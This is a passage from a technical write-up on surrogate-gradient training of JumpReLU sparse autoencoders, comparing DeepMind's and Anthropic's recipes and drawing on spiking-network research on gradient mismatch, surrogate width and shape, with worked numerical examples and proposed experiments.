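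This derivation uses two hand-picked inputs, and nobody seems to have measured how often real latents are in this position. The encoder also learns from inputs that do activate the latent, and might learn the same distinction from them. The noise that DeepMind's method keeps out of the encoder is also a concern. It may explain why the team's attempt at extra pseudo-derivatives worked less well, if they kept their usual narrow bandwidth. A wide window averages over many more examples, which is probably why Anthropic's recipe combines it with a surrogate for every parameter. However, most of those examples are too far from the threshold for a small weight change to move them across it.

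### Anthropic's recipe, term by term

Conerly and colleagues published their recipe as informal lab notes, without benchmark results. They said that they hadn't "extensively ablated" their decisions, meaning that they hadn't tested them all by changing one at a time. They use the recipe both for autoencoders and for crosscoders, which are dictionaries that can cover several layers of a model at once. For an autoencoder the loss is

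L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ_S · Σ tanh(c · fᵢ · ‖dᵢ‖) + L_P

where fᵢ is the output of latent i and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of its decoder direction. The activation function is JumpReLU, and the trained parameter is the logarithm of the threshold, t, so that θ = eᵗ. The last term, L_P, is a small penalty on inactive latents, which the section on units that never fire takes up.

The middle term replaces DeepMind's count of active latents. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and c = 4 sets how quickly. Including ‖dᵢ‖ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking an activation and lengthening the decoder direction to compensate. For a decoder direction of length 1, the penalty and its slope are as follows.

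| Activation f | Penalty tanh(4f) | Slope of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 3.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

This penalty is nearly constant for strong activations, like the L0 penalty, but has a steep slope for weak ones, like an L1 penalty. That slope is an ordinary derivative, so it trains the encoder weights of every weakly active latent for sparsity without any surrogate, which DeepMind's penalty never does.

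How much this matters depends on where the thresholds are, because an active latent can't have a value below its threshold. Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic start t, the logarithm of the threshold, at 0.1, which makes the threshold about 1.1, where the penalty is nearly flat. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to an open-source library for training dictionaries, gives settings meant to match Anthropic's, but they include a starting threshold of 0.1. If that number is the threshold and not its logarithm, as the setting's name suggests, dictionaries trained with these settings begin with a much stronger sparsity gradient on their encoders than Anthropic's.

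Part of DeepMind's derivation also no longer holds with the tanh penalty. When a latent switches off at its threshold, the penalty falls by tanh(4θ). Autograd estimates that drop by multiplying θ by the slope of the penalty at the latent's current output. The output is 0 just below the threshold and θ just above it. Averaging the slopes at these two outputs gives the exact drop for the squared error, because it is quadratic, but not for tanh. At θ = 1.1 the slopes are 4 and 0.002, so the average estimate is 2.2, while the true drop is 1.0. At θ = 0.1 the estimate is 0.37 and the true drop is 0.38, so the estimate is accurate for small thresholds.

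The error could also be in the opposite direction. The printed penalty takes the absolute value of f, and autograd software normally sets the slope of an absolute value to 0 at zero. In that case, inactive latents contribute nothing, and at θ = 1.1 the penalty barely moves the threshold.

The bandwidth ε is 2, against DeepMind's 0.001, although the ratio overstates the difference because Anthropic scales its activations to be much larger.

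Finally, λ_S rises linearly from zero until the last step of training, and 20 is a reasonable default for its final value. Each dictionary begins with roughly 10,000 active latents per input, and the growing penalty pushes it to use fewer. In DeepMind's runs of 8 billion tokens, the sparsity coefficient reached its full value after about 0.5% of training.

### Whether the surrogate reaches the encoder at all

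Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic write that the gradient flows through the straight-through estimator "to all model parameters, not just the JumpReLU thresholds". But the derivative they give for JumpReLU with respect to its input is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, with no surrogate term. Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind use the same derivative in their pseudo-code, and note in a comment that they don't apply the estimator to that input. Going by the formulas alone, Anthropic's encoder weights get no more surrogate gradient than DeepMind's.

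Anthropic's code may include the extra term that the printed formula omits. Alternatively, the formula may be right and the sentence may refer loosely to the tanh penalty, whose ordinary gradient does reach the encoder and the decoder. The first explanation seems more likely, since the sentence explicitly contrasts the method with DeepMind's. The printed formulas also contain at least one other mistake. They give the derivative with respect to t as −eᵗ/ε, which is the correct derivative for the threshold, but t is the threshold's logarithm, so the chain rule requires another factor of eᵗ.

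The SAELens guide lists the bandwidth, the starting threshold and the penalty but doesn't describe the backward pass, so it doesn't settle whether other people's dictionaries send the surrogate gradient to every parameter. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), which reports the main public tests of Anthropic's recipe, is no clearer. One appendix defines a pseudo-derivative for the threshold only, while another describes gradients flowing "through the JumpReLU threshold to the rest of the model parameters".

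If the first appendix matches the training code, the dictionaries that provide the best public evidence for sending a surrogate gradient to every parameter were trained with it sent only to the thresholds.

### How the recipe performed

The researcher who had struggled with DeepMind's version found Anthropic's recipe much easier to use. Changing the sparsity coefficient changed L0, training did not need a huge number of tokens, and the method worked on toy models. *Sparse but Wrong* does not directly test the difference between the two recipes, because its experiments compare Anthropic's with BatchTopK and not with DeepMind's.

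The paper's toy experiments use artificial data with 50 true features that point in perpendicular directions in a 100-dimensional space. The most common feature is present on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%, and some features tend to occur together. An average input contains 11 features, so a perfect dictionary would have an L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries on 15 million samples with a range of sparsity coefficients. The JumpReLU dictionaries trained successfully, and their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of coefficients. A later section examines this tendency.

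The language model test used JumpReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries trained on a billion tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It included sparse probing, which checks whether a simple classifier can detect some property of a text from a few latents, in this case 16. The benchmark contains over 100 such tasks.

The two kinds of dictionary performed about equally well at low L0. At high L0 JumpReLU did much better, in the paper's words, though the plotted F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) only range from about 0.78 to 0.84. Both methods did best at an L0 of roughly 200 to 300, and JumpReLU's advantage appears mostly above that range, while most public dictionaries have an L0 below 100. A method that tolerates too high an L0 is still useful to someone who doesn't know the right value.

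Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest two explanations. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK in effect has one for the whole dictionary, which can be too high for some latents and too low for others. They also expect JumpReLU's thresholds to be better coordinated with its other parameters, because the thresholds receive a gradient. In support, they found that BatchTopK's encoder biases varied much more from latent to latent, as if they were compensating for the missing thresholds, and that JumpReLU's thresholds varied more as L0 rose.

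Both observations fit the first explanation at least as well as the second. A DeepMind-style dictionary also has separate thresholds that receive a gradient, so outperforming BatchTopK is not evidence for sending the surrogate gradient to the encoder.

### What else changed

Even a direct comparison between the two JumpReLU recipes would not isolate the surrogate.

| Setting | DeepMind, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 |
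|---|---|---|
| Parameters that receive the surrogate | Thresholds | All, according to the text |
| Sparsity penalty | Number of active latents | Tanh of each activation |
| Bandwidth ε | 0.001 | 2 |
| Starting threshold | 0.001 | About 1.1 |
| Sparsity coefficient rises over | First 10,000 steps | The whole run |
| Measures against dead latents | None | Extra penalty, special starting biases |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 32,768 |
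| Adam momentum | 0 | 0.9 |
| Typical length of an activation vector | 1 | √n, for n dimensions |

Some of these differences look less important than others. In their language-model runs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the sparsity coefficient over only the first 100 million tokens and held it fixed for the remaining 900 million, so that the penalty wouldn't keep changing for most of training. Their dictionaries still trained well, so raising the coefficient slowly over the whole run can't be essential.

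The bandwidth and the starting threshold are stronger candidates. The SynthSAEBench dictionaries were trained successfully using DeepMind's procedure with larger values for both, which is evidence against the idea that toy models need a surrogate on the encoder. For DeepMind's penalty, the SAELens example similarly sets both values to 0.01, ten times DeepMind's, and SAELens recommends training on at least 2 billion tokens. If L0 still hasn't fallen by the end of a run, it suggests a larger bandwidth and possibly a higher starting threshold.

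The tanh penalty is another plausible cause, particularly of the quick response to the sparsity coefficient. Under DeepMind's recipe, the coefficient affects a latent directly only when its pre-activation falls in the narrow window around the threshold. Under Anthropic's, the penalty also pushes every weakly active latent towards zero on every input, and a larger coefficient strengthens that push immediately. L1 dictionaries, which have neither thresholds nor surrogates, respond in the same way.

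### An experiment that would separate the causes

The cleanest test would be to train eight versions of the dictionary, one for each combination of three choices: a surrogate gradient for the thresholds alone or for the pre-activations too, an L0 or tanh penalty, and a narrow or wide bandwidth. Everything else in the table would stay fixed, including the starting threshold and the measures against dead latents. Each version would need runs with several sparsity coefficients and several random seeds.

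Sending the surrogate gradient to the encoder takes little code, just the (θ/ε)·K term in the backward pass of JumpReLU and the matching term in that of the L0 penalty. Another version should use the tanh penalty but block its ordinary gradient from reaching the encoder. Otherwise, a good result for tanh could come from either the shape of the penalty or the extra gradient it sends to the encoder.

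The comparison should match dictionaries by L0 rather than by sparsity coefficient, because the same coefficient has a different effect under each penalty. It should also record how many tokens each run needs before L0 settles, since this is the difference people noticed in practice.

Reconstruction error would be a poor way to choose the winner. In one of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy experiments, a dictionary containing exactly the true features but limited to an L0 of 5 instead of 11 had an error of 4.88. A trained dictionary with the same L0 mixed the features together and had an error of 2.73. The comparison should therefore start with toy data, where the experimenter can check directly whether each latent matches a true feature and a run needs only about 15 million samples. Sparse probing on a language model could follow.

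No published study appears to have run this comparison. If sending the surrogate to the encoder matters, it should help even when the penalty and the bandwidth stay the same. The example of inputs A and B suggests looking for the benefit in latents that must distinguish inputs with nearly equal pre-activations. If the benefit disappears once the bandwidth is wide, DeepMind's method may only have needed a wider bandwidth.

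## Does the surrogate gradient point the right way?

Training a dictionary's encoder with a surrogate gradient is worthwhile only if following that gradient improves the dictionary. Spiking-network researchers have studied a similar problem called gradient mismatch, the difference between the gradient used in training and the true gradient of the loss.

The true gradient of a deterministic spiking network is zero almost everywhere, so every usable surrogate differs from it, and we can tell little about a surrogate's quality from the size of the difference. A fair comparison needs a network whose true gradient isn't zero. In *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, Julia Gygax and Friedemann Zenke used networks whose neurons fire at random and networks with steep smooth curves in place of the steps.

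### One noisy neuron

For the firing probability of a noisy neuron with membrane potential U, Gygax and Zenke mostly use a sigmoid with steepness β:

P(spike) = sigmoid(β(U − θ))

With θ = 1 and β = 10, a potential of 0.95 gives a firing probability of 0.38. The output on each trial is still 0 or 1, but the average over many trials is 0.38 and changes smoothly with the potential. The slope at 0.95 is 2.35, so raising the potential by 0.01 raises the firing probability by about 2.4 percentage points. If the surrogate derivative is the slope of the same sigmoid, it is exactly the derivative of the neuron's expected output.

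Other kinds of noise give other surrogates. Zhai, Kang and colleagues (2026) show in *Noisy group neurons with synchronous resetting for high-performance spiking neural networks* that Gaussian noise gives a bell-shaped surrogate. Uniform noise between −a and a gives a rectangle of width 2a and height 1/(2a), which is DeepMind's rectangular kernel with ε = 2a.

The match is of limited use because most spiking networks have no noise. A deterministic neuron is the limit where the sigmoid is infinitely steep and the matching surrogate infinitely narrow. Gygax and Zenke note that training becomes unstable as the surrogate approaches this limit. Practitioners therefore deliberately choose a surrogate wider than the one that matches their network.

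### Why the match fails with several layers

Suppose a hidden neuron connects with a weight of 1 to a noisy output neuron with a threshold of 0.5 and a steepness of 10. The output neuron fires with probability 0.007 when the hidden neuron is silent and 0.993 when the hidden neuron fires. A small increase in the hidden neuron's firing probability therefore raises the output neuron's firing probability by 0.987 times as much.

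Backpropagation instead uses the slope of the output neuron's sigmoid at the input that arrived, which is either 0 or 1. The curve is nearly flat at both points, with a slope of only 0.066. The surrogate gradient is therefore about 15 times too small, even though its shape matches the noise perfectly.

The general reason is that the average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the factors are independent, and a neuron's activity depends on the neurons before it. Gygax and Zenke find a weaker justification in stochastic automatic differentiation, a method for differentiating programs that make random choices. One version of it, which works with backpropagation, computes the expected output of each layer given the spikes that occurred in the layer before. Surrogate gradients with a matching shape are identical to this version, but it is biased, as the example shows. A deterministic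 network adds a further bias because it produces one fixed pattern of spikes for each input instead of sampling many, though Gygax and Zenke report that this bias is often small.

### A surrogate with the wrong sign

A gradient that is 15 times too small still points downhill. Gygax and Zenke built a tiny network to see whether a surrogate gradient can point uphill. An input x reaches a unit g through a weight w. g feeds two units, h₁ and h₂, through weights v₁ and v₂, and these feed the output y through u₁ and u₂. Every unit is a sigmoid with a steepness of 100, which is nearly a step but still has a true gradient. The backward pass uses a sigmoid with a steepness of 25.

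They set x = 1, w = 0, v₁ = 0.05, v₂ = 0.1, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1, which makes g equal to 0.5. The derivative of y with respect to w is a sum over the two paths, multiplied by factors that are always positive, so the derivative has the same sign as the sum.

| Path | Product of weights | True slope | True contribution | Surrogate slope | Surrogate contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through h₁ | +0.05 | 0.0701 | +0.00351 | 0.2271 | +0.01135 |
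| Through h₂ | −0.10 | 0.0066 | −0.00066 | 0.1731 | −0.01731 |
| Total | | | +0.0028 | | −0.0060 |

Raising w increases both h₁ and h₂, which push the output in opposite directions. In the real network, h₂ is already at 0.993 and can hardly rise further, so the path through h₁ dominates. Under the flatter surrogate, h₂ still responds to w, and the path through h₂ has twice the weight. With the other factors included, the true derivative is about +0.70 and the surrogate derivative is about −2.98. A training step based on the surrogate would be large and in the wrong direction.

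In this network, any surrogate with a steepness below about 42 gives a gradient with the wrong sign, and any steeper one gives the right sign. The weights are hand-picked, so the example proves that sign errors can happen but not that they are common. The same network has regions where the true gradient is practically zero but the surrogate still provides a direction that reduces the output.

### The closed-loop test

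A surrogate gradient that differs from the gradient of the real loss might still be the exact gradient of another, smoother loss. Training would then be heading for a minimum of that smoother loss. Neftci and colleagues' "virtual" loss suggests this view, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* still presents surrogate training this way in 2026.

Gygax and Zenke tested whether the surrogate gradient is the gradient of some function. They moved the parameters of their small network around a circle and added up the changes in output that the gradient predicted along the way. For the gradient of any function, these changes must sum to zero, because the path ends where it began. The sum was zero for the true gradient of the smooth network, but not for the surrogate gradient, even with more and smaller steps.

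So the surrogate gradient is generally not the gradient of any loss. Surrogate training usually reduces the real loss, but it is not guaranteed to end at a minimum of that loss or any other.

### How misalignment grows with depth

If each layer adds its own error, the gradient's direction should get worse as it travels back through the network. *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Van den Berghe, Stroobants and colleagues, 2025) measured this in spiking networks with four layers of 64 neurons. It compared gradients from surrogates of different steepness using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For shallow surrogates, the similarity to the reference gradient fell towards 0 in the deeper layers, and the paper concluded that weight updates there become essentially random.

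However, the reference was another surrogate, with a steepness of 100, rather than a true gradient. A surrogate this narrow gives a substantial gradient only to the few neurons close to their thresholds, while a shallow one gives a gradient to almost all of them. The two would therefore disagree in direction even if the shallow one were useful. The paper also includes a derivation in which surrogate slopes are larger than the true ones and the excess accumulates with depth. With the paper's formula, this is true only for a steepness below 1, but the experiments used values from 1 to 100.

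The effect on training was also smaller than one would expect from near-random updates. When Van den Berghe and colleagues trained a drone controller to imitate recorded flights, a supervised task, the surrogate's steepness barely affected the result. In reinforcement learning, where the controller learned by trial and error, shallow or gradually changing surrogates improved performance by a factor of 2.1. They attribute this to gradient noise that helps the controller explore. But the controller had only two hidden layers, so these results are weak evidence about networks as deep as the one in which they measured alignment.

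Much deeper spiking networks do train successfully. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* cites QKFormer, a spiking transformer that reaches 85.65% accuracy on ImageNet, about as good as modest conventional transformers of similar size. *A2SG* (2026) argues that inconsistency with the true gradient still limits surrogate methods, and that reshaping the distribution of membrane potentials has not fixed the underlying problem.

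### A dictionary with a jittered threshold

A standard dictionary avoids most of these difficulties because it has one thresholded layer. An encoder weight affects only its own latent, so for a single input no second path like the one through h₂ can reverse the sign. The loss after the step is a squared error, so averaging the slopes on the two sides of a jump gives the exact average slope across it. In the two-layer example, both slopes were far too small.

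This makes it possible to connect DeepMind's threshold estimate directly to the theory of noisy neurons. Suppose training shifts one latent's threshold by a random amount for each input, spread evenly between −ε/2 and ε/2, while the other latents stay fixed. An input whose pre-activation z lies in the window around θ now activates the latent with probability

½ + (z − θ)/ε

Raising θ lowers this probability at a rate of 1/ε. Each time the latent switches off, the squared error grows by some amount D and the penalty falls by λ. The gradient of the loss, averaged over the jitter, is therefore (D − λ)/ε for an input in the window and zero for any other. If r is the reconstruction error with the latent active and d is its decoder direction, then

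D = 2z d·(r + ½zd)

DeepMind's estimate has the same form, with I = 2θ d·(x − x̂) in place of D, but I uses the error in whichever state the latent is in. With a decoder direction of length 1 and a narrow window, I is too small by about θ² when the latent is active and too large by about θ² when it is inactive. A narrow window contains nearly equal numbers of inputs on each side, so these errors cancel on average. The difference between the two gradients shrinks to zero in proportion to ε.

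In the batch worked out by hand earlier, DeepMind's method gave a gradient of 1.0, with contributions of 1.10 from the input 0.75 and −0.10 from the input 0.85. The jittered version gives contributions of 0.46 and 0.62, and a gradient of 1.085, close to the 1.08 from the exact formula. Both contributions now have the right sign, so losing one of the inputs would not reverse the gradient.

This suggests using D instead of I in the estimator, which requires no actual jitter or extra forward pass. For a decoder direction of length 1, the code would add half of z to d·(x − x̂) when the latent is active, subtract half of z when it is inactive, and multiply the result by 2z. According to the derivation, this should reduce the noise in the thresholds' gradients, but the benefit has not yet been measured in a real dictionary.

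### Noise inside the neuron and variation across the data

The two gradients agree, but they have different meanings because the randomness in an ordinary dictionary comes only from the data. An input near the threshold contributes to the gradient only as a proxy for inputs exactly at the threshold.

A wider window adds bias only when the network has no real jitter. With jitter, the width ε describes the noise in the network, so the gradient is exact however large ε is.

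Adding real noise during training could justify a wide surrogate, but it would produce a different dictionary. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise before the JumpReLU step. At the two noisiest settings, L0 fell to 122 and 203, below the target of 256, because the noise pushed pre-activations below their thresholds faster than the sparsity loss could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, L0 overshot the target by 30%.

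Zhai and colleagues found that noise can lower accuracy in spiking networks too. Adding Gaussian noise to single neurons reduced it from 76.5% to 74.7% on CIFAR-100, an image classification benchmark, but averaging the outputs of eight noisy neurons raised it to 78.1%. They attribute the gain partly to reduced mismatch, because the group's average is closer to the smooth curve whose slope the surrogate uses. However, eight neurons can also send graded values instead of a single bit, so the improvement may come from the extra information.

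### The missing part of the encoder's gradient

The easiest way to judge whether the encoder should receive a surrogate gradient is to work out the full gradient of the expected loss. The simplest parameter to start with is the encoder bias b, which is added to a latent's pre-activation.

Raising b by a tiny amount δ has two effects. Where the latent is already active, its output rises by δ, and the squared error changes by −2δ d·(x − x̂). In addition, inputs with pre-activations between θ − δ and θ now activate the latent. Their share of the data is p(θ)·δ, and each one adds the penalty λ and reduces the squared error by I on average. So

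∂E[L]/∂b = −2E[d·(x − x̂) · H(z − θ)] + (λ − E[I | z = θ]) · p(θ)

The gradient has two parts. The first is the ordinary gradient from active latents, and the second is the boundary term, which comes from inputs crossing the threshold. Threshold-only training omits the boundary term. The decoder's gradient has no boundary term because changing the decoder doesn't affect which latents are active.

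Suppose the one-latent dictionary receives inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2, with θ = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and b = 0. The latent reconstructs every active input perfectly, so the ordinary gradient for b is zero. The boundary term is (0.1 − 0.64) × 0.5 = −0.27, so the expected loss would fall if b rose. Threshold-only training leaves b unchanged.

The boundary term missing from the gradient for b is exactly the threshold's gradient with the opposite sign, so it is zero once the thresholds have settled. In the example, θ falls to 0.32, and at that point changing b brings no further improvement. Leaving the term out may even help before then, because raising b to let in more inputs would also make every active value too large, while lowering θ lets them in without doing so.

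DeepMind replied to the objection by arguing that sparsity can be left to the thresholds. This is therefore right for the encoder bias, at least once the thresholds have settled.

### Threshold-only training fails the loop test

The same example shows that DeepMind's method doesn't follow the gradient of any loss either, even with a perfect estimate of the threshold gradient. If θ and b move around a small rectangle and return to their starting values, the changes in loss that the method's gradient predicts along the four sides don't add up to zero, as they would for the gradient of a loss.

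| Move | Threshold-only gradient | With the boundary term |
|---|---|---|
| θ from 0.8 to 0.9, with b = 0 | +0.0312 | +0.0312 |
| b from 0 to 0.1, with θ = 0.9 | +0.0058 | −0.0252 |
| θ from 0.9 to 0.8, with b = 0.1 | −0.0227 | −0.0227 |
| b from 0.1 to 0, with θ = 0.8 | −0.0063 | +0.0167 |
| Sum | +0.0080 | 0 |

Adding the boundary term gives the true gradient of the expected loss, so the sum becomes zero. But for θ and b, training stops at the same points with or without the term, so failing the loop test does not by itself mean that training ends at a bad solution. The same caution applies to using Gygax and Zenke's result for dictionaries.

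### Encoder weights can turn the boundary

The argument that justifies threshold-only training for the bias does not extend to the encoder weights. A latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activation vectors. Changing the threshold only shifts this boundary, and rotating it requires changing the encoder weights.

For the weights, each input's contribution to the boundary term is multiplied by the input itself:

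E[(λ − I) · x | z = θ] · p(θ)

When the threshold has settled, I equals λ on average over the inputs at the boundary. The expression is then zero only if I is unrelated to x among those inputs. It is not zero if activating the latent would help for some of them and hurt for others, and the two groups lie in different directions. For inputs A and B from the previous section, for example, the threshold gradient was zero but the encoder gradient was (0, −5.5).

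All inputs at the boundary have the same pre-activation, so the remaining term has no component along the encoder's current direction. It can only turn the encoder towards the borderline inputs that the latent would help reconstruct.

The derivation also shows that the encoder receives only part of the reconstruction gradient, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe it as trained purely to reconstruct. That part comes from latents that are already active and leaves out the change in error when a latent switches on or off.

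How much this matters depends on how strongly I varies with x at the boundary. The formulas don't determine that, but an experimenter could measure it on an existing dictionary without any training. For a latent with a density of 0.1 at its threshold, a window of 0.001 would include about 10,000 inputs from 100 million tokens. The experimenter could split these in half and compute the average of (λ − D)·x for each half, using D because it is less noisy. If the two averages point in unrelated directions, the term is too small to detect and DeepMind's simplification probably does little harm.

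If they agree, the next step is to turn the encoder slightly against this gradient and check that the loss falls on new data. A training run would then need to test whether the benefit persists despite the noise of ordinary batches. The most informative run would apply the boundary term to the encoder weights but not to the bias, with the same penalty and bandwidth as a threshold-only run. The comparison should again include toy data with known features, because a lower loss alone would not show success.

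### Several dictionaries in one model

Depth-related mismatch hardly matters for a single dictionary trained to reconstruct activations, but it can matter when researchers train dictionaries on the language model's output.

McDougall and colleagues did this for a few of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. After ordinary training, they inserted the reconstructions into the model's forward pass and finetuned the dictionaries on a mix of reconstruction error and the change in the model's predictions. The gradient therefore passes back through the rest of the language model. With one dictionary inserted, it still crosses only one thresholded layer of latents, but the loss is no longer a simple squared error in the latent's output, so averaging the slopes on the two sides of a jump isn't exact. The error should be small when the threshold is small, because the jump is then small and the model's response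 can curve only slightly across it.

The problem of depth returns when several dictionaries are inserted and trained together. Suppose a latent in an early dictionary switches on with a value of 0.5 and passes it, with a weight of 1, to a latent in a later dictionary. The later latent has a threshold of 1, and its pre-activation would otherwise be 0.6. The added 0.5 raises the pre-activation to 1.1, so the latent becomes active and its output jumps from 0 to 1.1.

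The ordinary derivative of the later latent is 0 while it is inactive and 1 while it is active. Multiplied by the early latent's value of 0.5, this predicts a change of 0 or 0.5, or 0.25 on average. The real change is more than four times that average. Threshold-only training would therefore misestimate the early latent's effect, because the backward pass misses later latents switching on. Passing a surrogate gradient through the later pre-activations would account for some of this switching, but would also introduce the errors that Gygax and Zenke describe.

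The size of the problem depends on how often one latent's activation pushes later latents across their thresholds. Researchers can measure the problem more directly here than Van den Berghe and colleagues could in their spiking networks, because no second surrogate is needed as a reference. For inputs near an early latent's threshold, they can run the model with the latent on and then off, letting all later latents respond, and record the change in loss. Averaging these changes gives the true gradient of the expected loss with respect to that threshold. Comparing it with the gradient from backpropagation, for one, two, four and eight inserted dictionaries, would show whether the mismatch grows with depth.

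## How wide the surrogate gradient should be

A surrogate derivative has a shape, a height and a width, and the dictionary recipes differ most in width. Experiments on spiking networks suggest that width should be chosen most carefully when thresholds are learned, as they are in a JumpReLU dictionary.

### Shape and height

Neftci and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had systematically compared surrogate shapes. Zenke and Vogels made that comparison in *The Remarkable Robustness of Surrogate Gradient Learning for Instilling Complex Function* (2021) by training the same small network many times, changing only the surrogate and the learning rate. In their synthetic task, each of 20 input neurons fired once per example, and the network had to sort the patterns of firing times into ten classes, which required a hidden layer.

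They tried the 2017 SuperSpike formula, the derivative of a sigmoid and a piecewise linear bump as the surrogate gradient. All three reached about the same best accuracy, though SuperSpike did so over the widest range of steepness and the piecewise linear bump over the narrowest. When they replaced the bump with a constant 1, as in Hinton's original straight-through estimator, the network did about as badly as one with no hidden layer.

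To test whether height matters, Zenke and Vogels compared surrogates that peak at 1, as most do, with a version whose peak grows as the bump gets steeper. The taller version did no harm unless gradients flowed through the reset or through connections between neurons in the same layer. Accuracy fell in the first case and dropped to chance in the second. Both paths form loops, which a dictionary doesn't have, and each pass around a loop multiplies the gradient by the surrogate again, so a tall surrogate can make the gradient explode.

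Zenke and Vogels also trained networks on handwritten digits and spoken words, but only with SuperSpike, so their evidence on shape comes from the synthetic task. *Stabilizing Spiking Neuron Training* (Herranz-Celotti and Rouat, 2022) compared six shapes on harder problems and found larger differences. Networks trained with a rectangular surrogate did well on some tasks but failed to learn next-word prediction at most learning rates. A triangular surrogate worked with ordinary spiking neurons but failed in a spiking version of the LSTM. SuperSpike again worked across the widest range of learning rates.

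Herranz-Celotti and Rouat could also predict a good height and width before training by requiring gradients to stay the same size from one time step to the next. But their networks had two recurrent layers, and this requirement can't apply to a dictionary because it has no time steps.

For dictionaries, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared rectangular, triangular, Gaussian and Epanechnikov (upside-down parabola) kernels on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using 2 billion tokens. All four gave almost the same fidelity at each L0. This agrees with Zenke and Vogels, but probably for a simpler reason. The density of pre-activations hardly changes across a window of 0.001, so any reasonable kernel gives nearly the same slope estimate. The result is therefore only weak evidence about whether shape matters at much larger widths.

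### Thresholds that change during training

In *Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks*, Kook, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn a threshold and a leak for each layer. They found that both common ways of setting the surrogate's width go wrong when the threshold becomes very small or very large.

The surrogate gradient can have a fixed width, or its width can grow with the threshold if the membrane potential is first divided by the threshold. The table shows both options for a rectangular surrogate with a base width of 1, and the remedy Kook and colleagues propose.

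| Surrogate | Window and height at θ = 0.1 | Window and height at θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | −0.4 to 0.6, height 1 | 4.5 to 5.5, height 1 |
| Width scaled by θ | 0.05 to 0.15, height 10 | 2.5 to 7.5, height 0.2 |
| Threshold-robust | 0.05 to 0.15, height 1 | 2.5 to 7.5, height 1 |

With a fixed width, a neuron with a small threshold θ gets gradients even when its potential is far from firing, while a neuron with a large threshold gets almost none. Making the width proportional to θ fixes this, but the chain rule then divides the gradient by θ, so the gradient is 50 times larger at a threshold of 0.1 than at 5. These factors multiply across layers.

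Multiplying each spike by the threshold θ during training fixes this. The neuron then outputs 0 or θ instead of 0 or 1, and the derivative gains a factor of θ, which cancels the division. After training, multiplying the next layer's weights by θ lets the spikes be 0 or 1 again.

Kook and colleagues compared the three surrogates on CIFAR-100, using starting thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2, two kinds of reset, and both rectangular and triangular bumps. The threshold-robust version was the most accurate in every case. In a separate test, it raised accuracy from 75.55% to 77.15% on CIFAR-100 and from 76.60% to 80.83% on DVS-CIFAR10, an event-camera version of CIFAR-10. The baseline in that test appears to be an earlier method that normally keeps thresholds fixed, so part of the gain may come from learning the thresholds rather than from the surrogate. The starting thresholds covered only a fourfold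 range, and the thresholds in a dictionary may vary much more.

### Fitting the width to the membrane potentials

The width can also follow the spread of the potentials. In *Adaptive Gradient Learning for Spiking Neural Networks by Exploiting Membrane Potential Dynamics*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that the learned scale and shift in a network's normalisation layers change during training and move the potentials out of a fixed window. They calculate the standard deviation of the potentials from these parameters and set the width to twice that value. At the start of training, with a threshold of 0.5, the width is about 1 and the window contains nearly half of all potentials.

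Jiang and colleagues' method reached 80.49% on CIFAR-100 with six time steps, 3.36 percentage points more than an earlier method that adjusts the width without allowing for the changes in normalisation. However, they also let each layer learn its own leak, and this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the leak from that of the new width adjustment.

*A2SG* shows more clearly how much the width contributes. Once per epoch, its training method searches each layer and time step for the width that makes gradients vary less between neurons and stay more consistent from one step to the next. In one network, this raised accuracy from 94.84% to 94.98% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.24% to 74.73% on CIFAR-100. Adding an asymmetric bump, which gives larger gradients to higher potentials, raised accuracy further to 95.29% and 75.21%. Adapting the width therefore produced about a third of the total gain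 on CIFAR-10 and half on CIFAR-100.

Shape mattered more in another, deeper network. With adaptive widths, a triangular bump reached 80.46% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and a rectangular one reached 78.60%. But the asymmetric bump would be a poor choice for a dictionary's thresholds. Kernel density estimation requires a kernel centred on the threshold, and a kernel with more weight above the threshold would estimate the slope at a higher threshold than the current one.

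*A2SG* also argues that narrow surrogates lead training to sharper minima, which tend to generalise less well. The argument rests on the fact that the slope of a bump with a fixed area grows as 1/width². It treats this slope as part of the curvature of a loss, but Gygax and Zenke showed that a surrogate gradient is generally not the gradient of any loss.

### The dictionary recipes on one scale

DeepMind uses a width of 0.001 for activation vectors with a typical length of 1, while Anthropic uses a width of 2 for vectors with a typical length of √n, where n is the number of entries. For Gemma 2 9B, n is 3,584 and √n is about 60. If the encoder weights stay the same, dividing all activations by 60 also divides the pre-activations by 60, so a width of 2 becomes about 0.033.

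| Recipe | Width as published | Typical activation length | Width at length 1 | Starting threshold at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Conerly and colleagues | 2 | 60 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 1 | 28 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

On this scale, Anthropic's window is about 33 times as wide as DeepMind's, instead of 2,000 times. The conversion is approximate because DeepMind keeps every decoder direction at length 1 and Anthropic doesn't. If a decoder direction has length 0.5, each unit of pre-activation contributes half as much to the reconstruction as it would at length 1, so a width of 2 is equivalent to about 0.017 on DeepMind's scale.

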